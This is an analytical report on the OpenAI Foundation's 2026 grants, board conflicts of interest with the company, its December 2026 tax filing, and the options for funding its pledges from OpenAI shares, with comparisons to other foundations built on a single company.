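The opposing worry is that the civil society program was built around a technology rather than the problems nonprofits need to solve. Makanju says the Foundation wants to learn whether and how AI can help, and that the people closest to problems should decide which are worth solving. But two of the program's three priorities are putting AI to work and helping nonprofits adopt it, and the cities program is specifically for AI projects, so a nonprofit that thinks its city needs better drains more than a better flood forecast has no suitable grant to apply for.

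Hepatitis C is a good test of AI tools because there are other ways to get more people treated. In 2019, Louisiana, one of the four states in the program, agreed to pay a drug company a capped amount for an unlimited supply of the pills for people in prison or on Medicaid. Treatment rose sharply, but many infected people still went without it. This suggests that price was a large part of the problem and that finding patients, which AI might help with, was another. Clinics could also find patients by hiring more outreach workers. If the coalition gave some clinics AI tools and others the same amount of money for staff, it could learn which approach cures more people per dollar.

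The natural alternative for farmers is cash. The $60 million could give 60,000 families $1,000 each, before delivery costs. Forecasts worth $1.41 to each of 100 million farmers would be worth $141 million in total, so they look like the better use of the money if they reach that many people. But a family facing hunger this season would benefit far more from the cash. The evidence that AI is a good remedy is fairly strong for forecasts and plausible for hepatitis C, but unavailable for the cities program, which had not yet chosen its projects. A separate concern is that wider adoption could enlarge OpenAI's market, since Digital Green built FarmerChat on OpenAI's models.

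### How much of the giving leaves the United States

Most of the money the Foundation has announced is for American institutions. All $100 million of the People-First grants went to US groups. The hepatitis C program covers four US states, and the five named recipients of Alzheimer's grants are all American.

The Foundation's clearest spending abroad is the $60 million for farmers, about 7 percent of the roughly $875 million it announced from April through October 2026. Adding the whole cities program and the $74.8 million PRISMA study of mothers and children raises the total to about $185 million, or around a fifth. That is a generous count, because the Rockefeller Foundation is paying for part of the cities program and PRISMA is partly American. But the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published how it will divide its money for jobs or most of its money for AI resilience, and some of that could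 go abroad. For example, Siddarth and Zaremba want to fund studies of how AI can help people in low- and middle-income countries.

This total excludes another program in Africa, *Horizon 1000* (2026), which the company OpenAI announced in January. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding and technology for 1,000 clinics and their communities, but nothing published shows that the OpenAI Foundation is paying for it.

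Grants for work abroad often go to American organizations first. The University of Chicago and the University of California will receive part of the farming money, and AIM for Scale's share passes through the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. The Foundation's tax return would normally list such grants among those to US organizations, so it will tend to understate how much of the work takes place in other countries. It will more accurately show how little of the money goes directly to institutions there.

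## Conflicts of interest between the Foundation and the company

In December 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sat only on the Foundation's board. As of November 23, the Foundation had announced no change to its board since Christiano's appointment in September.

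The same nine people approve charitable grants and oversee a business that could gain from some of those grants. The Foundation also owns shares in the company, which gives it another reason to favor the business.

### Duties to two boards

Suppose a charity asks the Foundation for $20 million to run a medical service on a competitor's AI model, which works better for the charity's patients than OpenAI's. A Foundation director should judge the request by how much it would help patients, but a company director has a reason to prefer that the charity use OpenAI's model. Someone who holds both positions may find it hard to set aside the company's interests when judging the request, even with good intentions.

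The usual remedy is for directors with a conflict to recuse themselves from the decision. But if all nine shared directors did so, only two would be left. The board could give such decisions to a committee of Kolter and Christiano, but it has apparently not announced one.

The overlap between the two boards also weakens the Foundation's control of the company, according to Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the restructuring. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but because the boards are nearly identical, its directors would usually be firing one of themselves (Obsolete, *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*).

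A shared director knows what the company is building and can press it to help a grantee. A board made up entirely of outsiders would depend on what the company chose to tell it. But two or three shared directors could provide this knowledge, so the need for it doesn't justify having nine.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged concerns about conflicts and board independence when they approved the restructuring, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. But the agreement with the California Attorney General requires a majority of independent directors only on the company's board. The Foundation's board needs just two directors who don't also serve the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* therefore judges that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

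OpenAI has described all the Foundation's directors except Altman as "independent". Under the California agreement, an independent company director can't be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the company's board decides which of its own members' relationships count as compromising.

### Directors' business interests

Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) found that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Christiano has said he owns no OpenAI shares, so the count is now six of 11, still a majority. The table combines findings from the *Update* and the report card.

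| Director | Known interests |
|---|---|
| Altman | More than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy |
| D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, and owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras |
| Ogunlesi | Founded Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
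| Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Ogunlesi also sits on the board of the investment company BlackRock, according to OpenAI. BlackRock bought Global Infrastructure Partners in 2024. When Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation described their careers and philanthropy but did not mention that their companies were customers.

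Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy, so a grant that raised the company's value wouldn't enrich him directly. His other investments are the larger concern. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares. OpenAI has also been in talks to buy power from Helion, another company Altman has invested in.

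The *OpenAI Report Card* calls these dealings a pattern of self-dealing. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock offerings, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

These are company contracts rather than grants, but they can still affect the Foundation's wealth. If the company overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, the Foundation, as a 26 percent shareholder, would bear about $260 million of the loss, more than it has announced for Alzheimer's research and public health data. The report card contains no evidence that OpenAI overpaid Cerebras or Helion.

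Some directors also have links to possible grantees. Altman has invested in Retro Biosciences, which is developing an Alzheimer's drug, and the Foundation funds Alzheimer's research. No public evidence shows that Retro has received a grant. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on the kind of problem the AI model safety program covers.

Kolter works at Carnegie Mellon, one of the largest recipients of Superalignment grants, and co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses. The Superalignment program began before Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so the grants aren't evidence of favoritism. But the best-qualified people to judge safety research often work in the field, and their employers are natural candidates for funding. It would be better for the director to leave the decision to others than to exclude those employers and miss good opportunities.

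### Staff from the company

Three of the five senior staff members Taylor introduced in March 2026 had worked for OpenAI: Wojciech Zaremba, Anna Makanju and Jeff Arnold. Zaremba and Makanju run two of the Foundation's three priority programs.

OpenAI has long paid employees partly in equity, so some former employees could have a large personal stake in its success. The Foundation has apparently not said whether Zaremba, Makanju or Arnold still own shares or have to sell them. Their experience is also useful, because Zaremba understands AI models better than most grantmakers and Makanju has worked with many of the governments and nonprofits that her program needs.

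Under the California agreement, the company must provide the Foundation with free staff support, and this support could also let company employees influence which grants the Foundation makes.

### New customers for OpenAI

A grant could expand OpenAI's market by paying an organization to buy its products or by teaching people to use them. The $100 million for the Common Health Coalition is a good test of this risk because it pays for AI tools that clinics will use to find patients with hepatitis C.

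Makanju does not mention any OpenAI product in announcing the grant. The company's own training for nonprofits is much more openly commercial. OpenAI said participants in its Nonprofit Jam would use ChatGPT to build tools for tasks like managing cases.

Sales to the coalition would add little to OpenAI's revenue. If the coalition spent a tenth of its grant on OpenAI's models, the company would receive $10 million, about 0.02 percent of its roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue. The longer-term gain could be larger, because a health system that trains its staff on one product may keep buying it for years. The coalition's choice of suppliers would be better evidence of whether the grant serves the company's interests than the wording of the announcement, but neither the coalition nor the Foundation appears to have published a rule for choosing them.

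The program for cities raises the same concern. OpenAI waives the ChatGPT license fee for state and local governments, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage. A city with 10,000 users would save $1.8 million a year on licenses but still pay for usage. If the Foundation then paid a nonprofit to build a city service on OpenAI's models, it would be developing a market that the company is already trying to enter.

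The clearest link between the Foundation's grants and an OpenAI product is FarmerChat, a farming app that Digital Green built on OpenAI's models. Digital Green had done so before the Foundation's grant, so the grant didn't cause that choice.

### Data for OpenAI's models

Public Data for Health could help the company by paying for measurements that the company's life sciences models can learn from. AI companies would otherwise have to make such measurements themselves or do without them.

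The best evidence against favoritism is that the results should be widely accessible. If OpenADMET publishes how 1,000 molecules affect the liver, Google and Anthropic can train on the same results as OpenAI. A funder that wanted to give OpenAI an advantage would do better to pay for private data. Funding public data is also easier to defend under the law on private benefit, because OpenAI gets nothing that its competitors don't.

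The timing of access could still matter. If OpenAI saw a dataset six months before everyone else, it could release a better model first and recruit customers before its rivals caught up. The Foundation could rule this out by promising that the company will receive data no earlier than other researchers. It has apparently not made that promise, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI has had early access.

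### Standing with officials

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a $500 million effort to prepare workers for an economy with more AI. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb lead it. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), RAISE US will work with governors, employers, workers and training organizations.

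Governors can sign or veto state laws on AI, so a company could benefit from a good relationship with them. Helping with job losses could also make a governor less inclined to blame AI companies for causing them.

OpenAI shares any such benefit with the other companies supporting RAISE US, which include Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Bank of America and Eli Lilly, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). The bank and the drug company presumably have reasons for joining that are largely unrelated to AI regulation. There is no public evidence that a governor has treated OpenAI more favorably because of the Foundation's support.

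### Softer criticism from newsrooms

The OpenAI Foundation's grant to the Lenfest Institute to train local journalists could give news organizations a reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI.

The training is about how to use AI rather than how to investigate the companies that make it. It could still improve coverage, since reporters who have used a chatbot are more likely to notice when a company exaggerates what chatbots can do.

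The Philadelphia Inquirer, which Lenfest owns, published Robert Weissman's criticism of the nonprofit in 2025, even though OpenAI had been supporting Lenfest's AI program since 2024. This is some evidence against a loss of independence, but it doesn't show whether editors decided not to pursue other stories. Researchers could compare how often funded and unfunded newsrooms investigate OpenAI, and check whether that changes after a grant.

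### Bills the company would otherwise pay

RAISE US is also the best example of the Foundation possibly paying on the company's behalf. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their businesses, while OpenAI's contribution came from its charity. It argues that the Foundation does not fully deliver on its mission when it pays for things the company could and would have funded.

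As with safety testing, a Foundation grant adds nothing if the company cuts its own spending by the same amount. If a grant replaced $20 million of company spending, outside shareholders would get about 74 percent of the savings, or $14.8 million.

The Foundation had its own reasons to join, since it had already set aside $250 million for economic work. But it has apparently not said how much it gave RAISE US, or whether the money came from the $250 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the company would have contributed if the Foundation had not.

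The company still does some charitable work itself. It funded its own economic policy projects in August and gave Lenfest's AI program another $10 million in September, after the Foundation had made its own grant to Lenfest. Annual figures for the company's giving would show whether it falls as the Foundation's rises. OpenAI reported a total for 2023 but has apparently not published a comparable one since.

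OpenAI's proposed gift of shares to the federal government could create a much larger transfer. Not For Private Gain notes that if the shares came from the Foundation, the company would gain an advantage over its competitors, because its other investors would avoid dilution.

### Researchers who judge OpenAI's models

A group that tests AI models may hesitate to report that OpenAI's latest model is dangerous if it depends on the Foundation to pay its salaries, especially when a grant is about to expire. A hospital that takes Foundation money usually doesn't face this conflict, because it has no reason to publish an opinion of OpenAI.

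Research in other fields suggests that this concern is real. In a 2017 Cochrane review of research on drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely than others to report favorable results and 34 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions. If independent testers judged AI models safe in half of their studies, the same 34 percent effect would raise that share to about two thirds.

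The effect can be much larger when an industry's survival is at stake. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with ties to tobacco companies, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The evidence is weaker in nutrition. In 2016 Chartres, Fabbri and Bero found that industry-funded studies were 31 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

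These comparisons don't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Drug companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. Lundh's team also found that industry-funded trials were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. The bias may instead come from which question a trial asks, what the drug is compared with, or a decision not to publish.

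The same could happen in AI safety. An evaluator might run an honest and careful test of whether a model gives rude answers, but never test whether it hides its goals. Every published result would be correct, but readers would get too favorable a picture of the model. The Foundation could influence the field this way by funding some questions and not others, without asking anyone to change a finding.

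Unlike a drug company, the Foundation has a legal duty to its mission, and a critical report could help its safety committee do its job. Christiano and Kolter would have good reason to want such reports. But the Foundation would also lose money if bad news lowered the company's share price.

Some arrangements have protected researchers from their funders' influence. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has received money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that confirmed the main findings of two major studies linking polluted air to earlier death, although stricter pollution rules would be expensive for the industry.

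Registering a study's plan in advance also helps. Kaplan and Irvin reported in 2015 that, among large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute, 17 of 30 showed a significant benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterward. Researchers had to start registering their main outcomes around 2000. Other changes may have contributed, but registration gave researchers less freedom to pick the most favorable outcome after seeing the data. AI evaluators could register the dangerous behaviors they plan to test for and publish the results whatever they find.

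The evaluator METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, began as a team within Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator that takes no payment can still depend on a company for access, because the company can decide who tests a model before its release. The Foundation could use its control of the company to guarantee that access, even for groups that refuse the Foundation's grants.

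### The company's own policy grants

The company's grants to 14 policy projects in August 2026 pose a more obvious conflict of interest, because they fund research on laws that could affect the company's profits. The grants follow up on *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals that OpenAI published in April. More than 400 people and organizations applied.

Some of the projects relate closely to OpenAI's interests. The European Centre for International Political Economy will develop a framework for a "Right to AI", and Brazil's Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada will evaluate the idea. A right to use AI could bring OpenAI more customers. The Abundance Institute will compare how US states can expand their electricity supply to meet demand from data centers. OpenAI needs data centers for its models.

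Some of the funded projects, such as the Tax Foundation's study, could lead to rules that cost OpenAI money. The Institute for Security and Technology will propose warning signs of uncontrolled self-improvement in AI systems and criteria for when companies and governments should respond. OpenAI said it wanted recipients to challenge its assumptions, including by testing its ideas. But it chose both the ideas and the people who would test them, so an unfavorable result would be more convincing than a favorable one.

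The projects run for six months, and their results are due in 2027. They receive cash and share up to $1 million in credits, which make it cheaper to study policy with OpenAI's models than with a competitor's.

The company has been more open about these small grants than the Foundation has about its much larger AI resilience grants. It named all 14 recipients and explained what each would do, although it didn't publish individual amounts. The company also funded alignment research through an intermediary, The Alignment Project, whereas the Foundation's own staff will recommend its model safety grants. The Foundation's approach leaves more of the selection to people with ties to OpenAI.

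### Safeguards that outsiders can check

The Foundation has several safeguards, but outsiders can verify few of them.

| Safeguard | What is public |
|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest policy | The California agreement requires one, but OpenAI has not disclosed its details |
| Recusal | The Foundation has apparently published no rule for grant decisions |
| Product neutrality | Applicants' choice of AI tools did not affect awards in the second People-First round, according to the Foundation |
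| Directors who serve only the Foundation | The names of both directors |
| Yearly training for shared directors | The requirement, but no confirmation that the training took place |
| Reporting of dealings with insiders | Certain grants and transactions, which appear in the yearly tax return |

The recusal the OpenAI Foundation announced for Christiano applies only to his government job, so it doesn't cover the Foundation's decisions about the Alignment Research Center or other groups he knows.

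The product-neutral rule is easier to test, because a journalist could ask recipients which AI tools they use and whether anyone at the Foundation recommended one. But the rule covers a $50 million program, and the Foundation has apparently not published an equivalent for its health, farming or city grants. The later rule is a clear improvement on OpenAI's *$50 million fund to build with communities*, which referred to "our tools" when the company launched the community fund in July 2025.

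Of the safeguards, the OpenAI Foundation's claim that it "operates independently" is the hardest to verify. It could mean that the Foundation has its own staff and budget, which is largely true, or that the company doesn't influence its decisions, which outsiders can't confirm. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

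### Further safeguards

Not For Private Gain wants the company to explain in its first annual report how shared directors handle their two sets of duties. It wants the report to cover cases in which the duties conflicted, what the directors decided, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The group also wants to know which directors the company considers independent and by what standard. It asks the Foundation to appoint an independent chief executive who can oversee the company as well as make grants.

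Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to get involved. Its review could reveal more about directors' business interests before OpenAI sells shares to the public. But the SEC's main job is to protect investors, so it would have little reason to ask whether a grant to a clinic was good for patients.

The Foundation could adopt some safeguards without a regulator. Open Philanthropy, for example, published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, including how it handled conflicts when investigating and recommending grants. It also disclosed conflicts in individual grants. When it announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it said that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Christiano and Dario Amodei, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

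Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, and readers could decide how much the relationships mattered. The OpenAI Foundation could attach a similar note to each grant, naming any director or staff member with a link to the recipient and saying whether they took part in the decision. For grants that involve AI tools, it could also report which company's products the recipient uses. These notes would take little effort, but the same nine people would still hold the majority. Changing that would require more directors from outside the company or the full separation that Judith Bell prefers.

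## The December 2026 tax filing and the problem of paying grants from OpenAI shares

In early December 2026, the New York Times disclosed the Foundation's tax return for 2025, its first since it received shares in the company. According to EconoTimes, the Foundation ended that year with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. It granted about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year. The Chinese financial site 金融界 noted in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) that the Foundation's total assets exceeded those of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

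Almost none of the Foundation's wealth is cash. A laboratory can't pay its staff in OpenAI shares, and they aren't listed on a stock exchange yet. To spend its wealth, the Foundation needs someone to buy the shares, lend against them or accept them as a gift.

### What the stake is worth

Investors usually value a private company by multiplying the latest price paid for a share by the number of shares. In October 2025 this put OpenAI's value at about $500 billion and the Foundation's 26 percent stake at $130 billion.

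The method can mislead because only a small part of the company changes hands. OpenAI later bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Because the deal covered only 0.8 percent of the company and OpenAI itself was the buyer, the price is weak evidence of what a quarter of OpenAI would sell for.

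| Date | Basis | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Press reports on the original restructuring plan | About $30 billion |
| October 2025 | 26 percent of the company | $130 billion |
| December 2025 | Tax return, equity only | $140.2 billion |
| December 2025 | Tax return, including share rights | $167 billion |
| 2026 | Pathways AI, with the company at $852 billion | $180 billion |
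| September 2026 | Not For Private Gain | Close to $200 billion |

It is unclear whether the two estimates from 2026 include the share rights. Both are below 26 percent of $852 billion, or about $222 billion. Dilution probably explains much of the gap. If a company worth $900 billion sells $100 billion of new shares, a shareholder with 26 percent ends up with 23.4 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, but the holding is still worth $234 billion.

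The stake's value has almost certainly risen since the end of 2025, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). The size of the increase depends on a funding round that OpenAI had not completed by December 1. In September the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and it lowered its targets to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

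### The warrant

The $26.8 billion in share rights is a warrant, which lets the Foundation acquire more shares later at a set price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive those shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, by October 2040, which would require growth of about 16.6 percent a year.

Suppose the shares started at $100, and the warrant lets the Foundation buy 100 million shares at $1,000 each. If the shares trade at $900 in 2040, they are worth nine times their starting price, but the warrant is worth nothing. If they trade at $1,500, the Foundation gains $500 on each share, or $50 billion in total. The company could settle that by giving the Foundation about 33 million shares.

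OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation's warrant covers. The nonprofit used to have a right to all profits above a cap. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the Not For Private Gain campaign, argues that outsiders can't tell how much of that right the warrant replaces without knowing the number of shares.

The warrant has value today because it has some chance of a huge payoff. But it can't pay for grants before 2040 unless the Foundation is allowed to sell it or borrow against it, and the terms aren't public. For grantmaking, $140.2 billion is a better measure of the Foundation's resources at the end of 2025 than $167 billion.

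### Turning shares into grants

The simplest route is a private sale. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it* that Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in OpenAI, was selling part of its stake in August. So private buyers exist, but a large seller may have to offer a discount, and private companies often reserve the right to approve a buyer.

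The company also wants money from many of the same investors. If the Foundation sold them $2.5 billion of shares, the sale might take some money away from the company's own funding round, which was already short of buyers. Nine of the 11 people deciding whether to sell are also responsible for the company's finances.

The company could instead buy shares from the Foundation, as it did from its employees. If every shareholder sold the same proportion of its shares, the Foundation would get cash and still own the same percentage of the company. Setting the price would be difficult, because a wrong price would hurt either the charity or the other shareholders, and the nine shared directors would be on both sides of the deal. An outside appraisal and a decision by the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would make such a sale easier to defend.

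Borrowing would let the Foundation make grants without selling shares at first. At 7 percent interest, a $2.5 billion loan would cost $175 million a year, more than the $130 million the Foundation was finalizing for AI resilience in June. The lender would probably want shares as security. If the Foundation pledged $5 billion worth of shares and the price fell by 70 percent, the pledged shares would be worth $1.5 billion, less than the loan. The lender could then demand more shares or early repayment, forcing the Foundation to sell while the price was low.

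Pathways AI also proposes advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a future product, such as a medicine, if someone develops it. They need little cash until the product exists, but they would share the reinsurance's weakness of being backed by one volatile stock.

The Foundation could also give shares directly to charities. Warren Buffett has given the Gates Foundation shares in Berkshire Hathaway nearly every year since 2006, but the foundation could sell those on a stock exchange. A university with a large endowment could afford to hold OpenAI shares for a few years, while a food bank could not. Gifts of stock would be a particularly bad way to fund AI safety testing, because the testers would lose money if they reported that OpenAI's models were dangerous.

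### Sales after a public listing

Selling shares would be much easier if OpenAI were public, but the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 rather than in 2026. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman called this an "ill-advised moment to go public".

Banks that organize a listing usually require existing shareholders to wait about 180 days before selling. With that wait, the Foundation could start selling on the market around July 2027 if OpenAI listed in January 2027, or around December if it listed in June. Until then, the Foundation would need another source of cash, unless OpenAI let it sell some shares in the listing itself.

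US securities rules would also limit how many shares the Foundation can sell, because it controls the company. Without a registered offering, a controlling shareholder can generally sell up to 1 percent of a company's shares in any three months, or one average week's trading volume if that is more. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 1 percent is $12.5 billion, so the Foundation could raise half of its $25 billion pledge in a single quarter.

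Inside information is a more serious obstacle. Most Foundation directors would know the company's results and its plans for new models before the public did. They could reduce the risk of insider trading by adopting a schedule of sales when they had no important unpublished information, and leaving a broker to carry it out.

### What has paid for the grants so far

Neither the Foundation nor the company appears to have said where the cash came from. It can't all have come from the nonprofit's old savings. The Foundation reported $14,048,303 in net assets at the end of 2024, which was about $27 million less than its 2025 grants and a small part of the several hundred million dollars it paid in 2026.

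The company may have paid for the first community grants, since OpenAI promised that money in July 2025, three months before the nonprofit had any ordinary shares to sell. The Foundation also may not have paid some of the grants in its 2025 return until 2026, because charities often record a grant when they promise it.

The Foundation could fund its larger 2026 payments through a private share sale, a company buyback, a loan, or a gift from OpenAI. It can't sell shares on the stock market because OpenAI isn't listed. The employee buyback shows that OpenAI had cash to repurchase shares, but CTech names only current and former employees as sellers.

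The 2025 tax return should show whether the company financed that year's grants, because Form 990 has a schedule on which a charity reports gifts and loans from related organizations and sales of assets to them. The same information for 2026 may not be public until late 2027.

### Paying for the $25 billion pledge at three share prices

Suppose the Foundation pays its $25 billion pledge over ten years, at $2.5 billion a year, entirely by selling shares. It starts with $140.2 billion in equity. If the share price changes before the first sale and then stays the same, the part of the stake it must sell is

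$25 billion ÷ ($140.2 billion × new price ÷ old price)

After a 70 percent fall, this is 59.4 percent ($25 billion ÷ $42.1 billion). The table also covers a gradual change, in which the price moves by the same percentage each year and the Foundation sells shares at the end of each year.

| Share price | Stake sold after a sudden change | Stake sold during a gradual change | Value left after a sudden change |
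|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 8.9 percent | 12.4 percent | $255 billion |
| Holds | 17.8 percent | 17.8 percent | $115 billion |
| Falls by 70 percent | 59.4 percent | 36.7 percent | $17 billion |

The Foundation can keep its $25 billion promise in all three cases. It could not raise that much by selling its whole stake only if the share price fell by more than 82 percent before the sales began. But if the price suddenly fell by 70 percent, the Foundation would have $17 billion left after keeping its promise, about an eighth of what it had at the start.

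These figures leave out interest, dilution and any discount to buyers. If the share price held but buyers demanded a 10 percent discount, the Foundation would have to sell 19.8 percent of its stake instead of 17.8 percent.

The Foundation could avoid this risk by selling $25 billion of shares at the start. If the price then fell by 70 percent, it would have about $35 billion left after paying the whole pledge, compared with about $17 billion if it had waited. If the price doubled, it would have $230 billion left, compared with $255 billion if it had waited. Selling early would therefore lose more if the price doubled than it would save if the price fell, but the Foundation would need the money far more after a fall.

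### Whether selling weakens control

The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the company's directors, because that power comes from its separate Class N shares. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation keeps this power as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its board can decide to give them up.

Ordinary shares do count in removing directors, which takes a two-thirds shareholder vote. However, shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares must support it.

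If OpenAI's share price held steady, paying the $25 billion pledge would reduce the Foundation's stake from 26 percent to about 21 percent, and the support needed to remove a director would fall to about 85 percent of the other shares. If the price suddenly fell 70 percent, paying the pledge would leave the Foundation with 10 to 11 percent, and removal would need about 75 percent of the other shares. Investors could then more easily remove a director who put safety ahead of profit, but the Foundation would still appoint the replacement and could choose someone with the same views.

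A public listing could matter more than the sales. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Public investors may pay less for shares that give them little say over the board, which would give the Foundation a financial reason to surrender its special rights. If giving them up raised the share price by 5 percent, the Foundation's ordinary shares would gain about $7 billion. The Foundation would first have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice.

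### Other foundations built on one company

Lilly Endowment, an Indiana foundation, began in 1937 with gifts of stock in the drug company Eli Lilly and has kept most of its wealth in that stock. The shares lost roughly 70 percent of their value between 2000 and early 2009, and the endowment's assets shrank by about two-thirds. Diabetes and weight-loss drugs later transformed the company, and by the end of 2025 the share price was more than 30 times its 2009 low. Lilly Endowment had become one of the richest foundations in the United States.

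Holding its shares eventually worked extremely well for Lilly Endowment, but its grantees first had to get through the years when the shares were down. The endowment would have avoided the fall by diversifying in 2000, but if it had waited until 2009 to diversify, it would have missed one of the largest gains any foundation has made. Nobody could have known in either year whether holding or diversifying was the better decision.

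The Novo Nordisk Foundation has the structure most like OpenAI's. It owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital through a holding company, but a special class of shares gives it about 77 percent of the votes. Novo Nordisk pays dividends and regularly buys back shares, and the holding company has used its income to build a separate portfolio worth more than $20 billion. Novo Nordisk's share price fell by about two thirds between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, but the foundation could still pay for grants without giving up control.

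OpenAI's foundation can't copy this yet. It has the special shares but apparently no dividends or separate portfolio, so it has to sell shares or borrow to raise money that the Danish foundation gets from its company's profits.

Holding a successful company can earn less than diversifying. In 2002 the trust behind the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania tried to diversify by selling the Hershey chocolate company. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, but local people feared for their jobs, the state's attorney general went to court, and the trust abandoned the sale. By the end of 2025 Hershey's shares were worth roughly four times Wrigley's offer, before dividends, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had risen more than sevenfold.

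The Hershey case also shows that a state may oppose a charity's attempt to sell control, even when a sale would make the charity's money safer. The OpenAI Foundation is in a better position because it can sell ordinary shares without selling control.

The Ford Foundation once owned most of the Ford Motor Company's stock, but it diversified. It started selling the stock to the public in 1956 and had sold everything by 1974. Around the time of the first sale, it announced about $500 million in grants to private colleges and hospitals. It gave up any future gains from Ford stock, but it has kept making grants for 50 years without depending on the company's car sales.

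### Selling early or holding

The case for selling early is that single stocks often do poorly. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor, found in 2018 that about four in seven US stocks since 1926 had earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. A few stocks produced most of the market's gains. OpenAI may turn out to be one of those few, but an investor who holds the whole market owns them without having to pick them in advance.

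Grantees also need stable funding. A ten-year study of Alzheimer's patients can't shrink by 70 percent in its fourth year and still produce useful results. The Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants by December and paid several hundred million, so it probably owed or expected to pay at least $500 million more. It could cover that by selling less than half a percent of its equity, so there seems to be no good reason to leave approved grants exposed to the share price.

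The Foundation has gained by keeping its shares so far. Shares worth $25 billion in October 2025 were worth about $38 billion by September 2026, based on Not For Private Gain's estimate of the stake. Because the Foundation is the controlling shareholder, a large sale might also make other investors doubt the company and push the price down, which would hurt the Foundation more than anyone else. No law forces it to sell, since the limits on business holdings don't apply to public charities, and Aprill concludes that it is still a public charity.

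Another argument for holding the shares is that they may be worth most when the mission needs money most. If OpenAI builds AI that puts millions of people out of work, its value will probably rise sharply, and the Foundation will have more to spend on helping them. Investors call this mission hedging. The hedge fails if a competitor builds that AI, because millions of people would still lose their jobs while the Foundation's shares fell. A mix of shares in several AI companies would protect against both possibilities, though the Foundation might then have an interest in the success of companies it doesn't control.

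A fixed schedule of share sales would spare the directors from guessing when to sell. If the Foundation sold 2 percent of its original shares every year, it would raise about $2.8 billion a year at the end-of-2025 price, slightly more than it needs for the pledge. After a sudden 70 percent fall, the same sales would raise only about $840 million a year, or $8.4 billion over ten years, and the Foundation would have to sell faster or break its pledge. Selling enough shares in advance to cover a few years of grants, and scheduling the remaining sales, would give recipients most of the protection against a fall and keep most of the possible gains.

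### A budget that depends on OpenAI's success

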